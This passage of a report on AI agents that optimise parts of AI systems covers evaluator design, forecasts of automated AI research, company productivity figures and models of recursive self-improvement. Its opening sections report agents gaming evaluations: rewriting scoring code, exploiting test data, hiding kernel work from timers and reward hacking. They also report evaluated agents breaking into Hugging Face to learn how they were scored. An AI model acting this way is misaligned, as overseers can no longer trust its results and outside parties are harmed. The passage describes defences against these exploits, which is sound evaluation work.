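| Repeated runs | Luck | Exploits and overfitting, which recur in every run | Four times the runs to halve the error |
| Equal budgets | Gains that come only from extra attempts or computing | Flaws in the score itself | Running the baseline as thoroughly as the new version |
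| Evaluator that the agent cannot edit | Tampering with the test or its records | Weaknesses in what the test measures | Separate machines or processes |
| Human review | Implausible results and shortcuts in readable code | Subtle faults in long programs | Expert time |

A held-out test becomes less reliable the more it is used. AIDE² used hidden scores to choose among 99 rewrites, so the best score may partly reflect luck. Hidden tests can also have the same gaps as visible ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, but it passed only 83.3% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, mainly because it accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The established suite contained only valid programs, and neither the model nor its supervisors had caught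 the omission.

Agents need equal budgets for a fair comparison, even when none of them exploits the measurement. The table on luck and exploits shows that an agent with 1,000 attempts will appear 0.7 points better than an equally good agent with 100. Repeated runs are the most reliable protection against this error, but they are expensive when each one involves training a model.

A locked evaluator would have stopped the agent in PostTrainBench that rewrote its scoring code, but not GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which exploited the test data without changing the evaluator. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes kernels that move their work to a queue on the chip that the timer doesn't measure. Its remedy is to run each kernel in a setting close to real use, with the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel cannot access. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, agents that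 OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Human review works best when something draws attention to a result. A speedup of 374 times is an obvious reason to read the code, and a lookup table is easy to recognise there. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six tricks seen during training, such as calling the original PyTorch operation or defining a kernel that never runs, and most are equally easy to spot. A program can do some of this checking. If a chip can move 4,000 gigabytes per second and a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 more, the kernel needs at least 2 milliseconds. A shorter measured time means that the kernel skipped something or the timer is wrong. Review is much less useful for the database that failed only on combined queries, because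 every part of its code looked sensible.

Telling an agent not to cheat is easy but has little effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared 552 pairs of attempts, with and without an instruction to do valid work. Agents hacked the reward in 61% of attempts without the instruction and 56% with it. Among agents that hacked both times, the share that recognised the result as invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the instruction, so it improved honesty about hacking more than it reduced hacking. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own search for signs of hacking after each new record. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems.

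### How good the evaluator has to be

An agent can tune a part unattended only as far as the evaluator is fast, cheap and hard to fool. A fast evaluator lets the agent try more changes, and a cheap one makes it affordable to repeat tests and keep fresh data for the end. If the evaluator is easy to fool, more attempts mainly produce more exploits.

These requirements conflict. A complete training run is much harder to fool than an isolated kernel test, but it takes hours or weeks instead of seconds. Kramár and colleagues faced the same choice with their probes. Training on very long prompts would have taken more than ten times as much compute and made the AlphaEvolve searches significantly more compute-intensive, so they trained the probes on shorter prompts and tested them on long ones.

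A common compromise is to run a quick test on every candidate and a slower one on the best few. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 kernels for one minute each, then tries the top ten in three one-hour training runs each. This takes about 47 hours, compared with 3,000 hours if every kernel went through the training runs. But the quick test must be fairly sound. Kernels that exploit its flaws get the highest scores, so they may take all ten places and exclude the legitimate kernels. The training runs would then reject all ten, and the search would produce no usable kernel until someone repaired the quick test.

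## What do forecasters expect by 2030?

Most published forecasts are about AI that could do all AI research without people. Very few predict when agents will tune a particular part of an AI system, such as its kernels or harness. In November 2026, some of the broad forecasts moved years earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

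### Forecasts about particular parts

Clark comes closest to giving a dated forecast for a limited domain. In May 2026 he wrote that a model could train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two", at least as a proof of concept with a model less capable than the best available. He expects this to be harder with the best models, because they cost far more and depend on many people's work. Such a demonstration would mostly combine steps that agents have already carried out separately, such as tuning the training script and post-training the result.

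Anthropic makes a narrower forecast, that Claude's code will be better than human code within the year. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic also cites the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every four months and reached 12 hours in early 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach about 96 hours in early 2027 and 768 in early 2028. Models succeed at tasks of this length only about half the time. That success rate is poor for most jobs but acceptable for an agent tuning a kernel, because the evaluator discards the failures.

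None of these forecasts gives a date by which agents will be able to optimise kernels, hyperparameters or harnesses. But a forecast about all AI research implies a minimum probability for each of these tasks, because an AI that can do all the research can also tune a kernel. Anyone who accepts a 60% chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 should therefore accept at least a 60% chance that agents will be able to do each part by then. The reverse does not follow, because agents might tune kernels well for decades without being able to choose a research direction.

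Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, which take far more. They define research as automatable once AI can match human researchers at the same cost, but note that companies may still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Similarly, an agent may be able to tune part of a system long before a company lets it do so without approval.

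### Forecasts about all AI research

The forecasts in the table come from Clark, OpenAI, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*) and a study in which METR questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The forecasts are for different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or chance |
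|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's study | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |
| Experts in METR's study | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
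| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either doubles effective compute. The figures from METR's study, which Cunningham and colleagues report, are the oldest in the table and predate most of the agents discussed in earlier sections.

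Clark bases his forecast on public benchmarks and on his view that AI research needs few brilliant ideas, because it consists mainly of scaling up a system, finding out what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He gives automated research only a 30% chance for 2027 because he thinks it needs some creativity, which AI had not shown in a transformative way as of May 2026. That reason has weakened since OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

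OpenAI's date is a target with no stated probability of success. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is making strong progress towards the target.

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a median of about 2030 for AI that can take over AI research, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that date. His median is now 2027. The group says the biggest single reason for the revision was METR's report on Anthropic, and its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Another member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought there was only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would speed up as much as they did.

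thezvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because the companies had already described the acceleration. That would make November's revision partly a late reaction to old evidence.

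### The companies' own figures

Forecasters who expect fast progress rely heavily on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies has measured any of the figures in the table.

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of code (Anthropic, May 2026) | Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Routine code counts as much as difficult code |
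| 8 times as much code (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | Lines that a typical engineer adds per day, compared with 2024 | More lines need not mean more progress |
| 4 times the output (Anthropic, March 2026) | Median estimate by 130 research staff of the effect of Claude Mythos Preview | People are guessing what they would have done without AI |
| 26% of research and development (Anthropic, August 2026) | Share of work in which Claude completes most of a task under supervision | Anthropic derived it from its own internal records |
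| 76% success on open-ended tasks (Anthropic, May 2026) | Coding sessions in which Claude needed no correction | Another Claude model judges success |
| 100-fold growth (OpenAI, six months to July 2026) | Share of research computing that goes to running coding agents | Measures use, not results |

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. It also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showing Claude only the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean that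 Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had made poor decisions.

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which median spending per researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

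Staff estimates of their own productivity are probably the weakest of these figures. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

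Direct measurements have given smaller effects, though with older models. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on a task when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that developers who came back for a later study took about 18% less time with AI, but the data fit anything from 38% less to 9% more. The true speedup may be larger, because the later study lost some of the developers and tasks that AI might help most.

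Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that artificial general intelligence will need new ideas. This is a serious objection to forecasts of automated research, but it matters much less for an agent that tunes a kernel or a harness, because that work is largely faster coding towards a goal that people have set.

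### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in a review that went further than any earlier outside one. Anthropic gave them information about its training runs and computing power, showed them results from unreleased models and let them interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

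The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 rise from 1 to 1.9, and without that contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

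People remain in control of the research and mainly use AI as an assistant. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and a large gain for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. For example, if AI made staff 12 times as fast, but steps it didn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs, had originally taken about 45% of the time, the whole process would be only twice as fast by Amdahl's law.

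Infobae also lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

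Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

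Even so, the estimate surprised forecasters who had expected a smaller effect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate also bears on METR's own 2025 study, in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029. If the index rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, as it roughly has in the past, Anthropic is already about halfway to that acceleration.

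### When does the loop speed itself up?

A company that works twice as fast because of AI has not necessarily started a loop that will keep accelerating. Better AI can do more research, which speeds up progress, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of these two effects that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. Then

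growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A is four times as high, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

While people do the research, R rises only if companies hire more of them or give them better resources. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that R rises in proportion to A, since more efficient software gives a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A gives

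growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table gives one example of each, assuming the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 24.0 |
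| All five | 43.7 | 87.4 |

With λ = 0.75, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. If this continued indefinitely, A would become infinite after about 75 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, so λ or β would have to change along the way. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, even though AI still does all the research. I. J. Good was therefore wrong to think that an explosion must follow once machines can design better machines.

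Historical data give a rough estimate of λ/β. If A grows at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down. Other estimates of software progress range from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training large models, to 10 times a year for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, these would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. The data are too uncertain to show which side of the border AI is on, even if research effort did rise in proportion to software efficiency.

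### Limits from computing power, people and time

Research effort may rise much more slowly than software efficiency, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

To see what a shortage of chips could do, suppose that

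R = √(W × E),

where W is the thinking that AI researchers do and E is the computing power for experiments. If W rises in proportion to A but E stays fixed, R rises only with the square root of A. The exponent in the growth formula falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, it drops from 0.25 to −0.125, so the acceleration turns into a slowdown and the fifth doubling takes 17 months instead of 6.

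More chips would help. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI can pay for more, although Cunningham and colleagues expect that economic loop to be slower. Limited electricity or capital could also hold it back, as could local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Researchers do not yet know how far clever thinking can replace experiments, since the one attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

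The work that people still do also limits how much research can speed up. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most 10 times as fast. Anthropic thinks people will remain better for now at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It also argues that each person can direct far more work than before, so progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never learns to make those choices well.

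*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a delay to the loop, the time between an improvement and the resulting increase in research ability. If each new model takes six months to train and release, the loop can run only twice a year, however strong it is. This favours improvements to parts that an agent can change quickly. An agent can use a better harness on its next run, but using a better architecture requires a new model.

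Companies could try to overcome these limits by running huge numbers of agents. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026, predicted that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI. Forecasts of very fast progress often depend on running this many agents. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought Research thought capabilities could leap a thousandfold within one year. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers range from a 2-fold to a 20-fold increase in the pace of progress.

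Naam replies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the available experiments do not support such large effects. More agents solve many problems faster, but each extra agent adds less than the last to the ability to solve harder ones. In the model above, this amounts to a low λ. If λ is 0.3, a thousand times the research effort makes progress only about eight times as fast. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data. Extra agents are more clearly useful for tuning a kernel, because they can test many versions at once and keep the fastest.

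### Is the loop strong enough now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's current strength. In past data, tripling effective compute has added about 7 points to a model's ECI score. With λ/β equal to 1, a tripling of software efficiency sustains itself only if research effort also triples. A 7-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

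They then compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, staff estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

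Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over about a year and a half, so the latest models may be adding more per point. The figure also depends on a fourfold gain that they consider very likely too high, and it applies this gain to all research, although people's work is only one input. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them describe the estimate as very loose and a first draft. They do not think there is overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

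Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts the staff estimates. If the true gain is between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey of technical workers, each ECI point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop needs to become about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

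Noahpinion argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each further gain in AI capability should speed up research by less, and that continued acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

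Naam's remaining argument, that there was no sign of faster progress, looks weaker after METR's report. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and a new kind of model can speed up progress without a feedback loop. METR's claim that AI caused most of the recent speedup is therefore the more important evidence against Naam, but outsiders cannot check it.

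The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the self-optimisation loop to become much stronger. He compares AI research to mathematics, Noahpinion reports, where models went from adding unreliably to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can practise on questions with checkable answers. He also estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

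The comparison fits kernels and training scripts well, because a program can score them within minutes. It fits new training methods less well, because a fair test takes longer and agents can exploit it. Owen and Bye found that their agents fell well short of a recent human method, and concluded in October 2026 that AI was still far from automating AI research, although progress had been exceptionally fast. Experiments are also limited by the supply of chips, which more thinking does not increase, so an automated researcher that does 50 times the work may spend much of its week waiting for results.

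### Rapid progress on a few parts

Agents are likely to improve some parts of an AI system much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that later fades. Suppose that overall efficiency depends on two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and agents can improve only the second. If each process initially uses 50 units of resources, making the second three times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 67. Another threefold gain cuts it to 56, and a third to 52. The agents keep improving the second process at the same rate, but the whole system hardly benefits any more. To sustain rapid overall improvement, they would have to start improving the first process too.

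Some parts can also improve only so much. If kernels already run at half of a chip's maximum speed, even perfect ones would be only twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still improve much further. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. A robot that picks much faster than people will clear the lower branches sooner, but it won't help anyone reach the top of the tree.

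A spurt could also raise benchmark scores more than general usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Agents might quickly improve at optimising code and training runs but make little progress in fields where data are scarce or success is hard to check. Some of the narrow progress might improve broad capabilities too, for example if an agent trying to raise a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

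This affects how much the recent acceleration at Anthropic implies about 2030. The index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, which are also the easiest for agents to practise and optimise. A temporary spurt would raise the index in much the same way as a self-sustaining loop. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which parts of Anthropic's training process are improving and how much further each can improve, but Anthropic redacted METR's account of what is driving the speedup.
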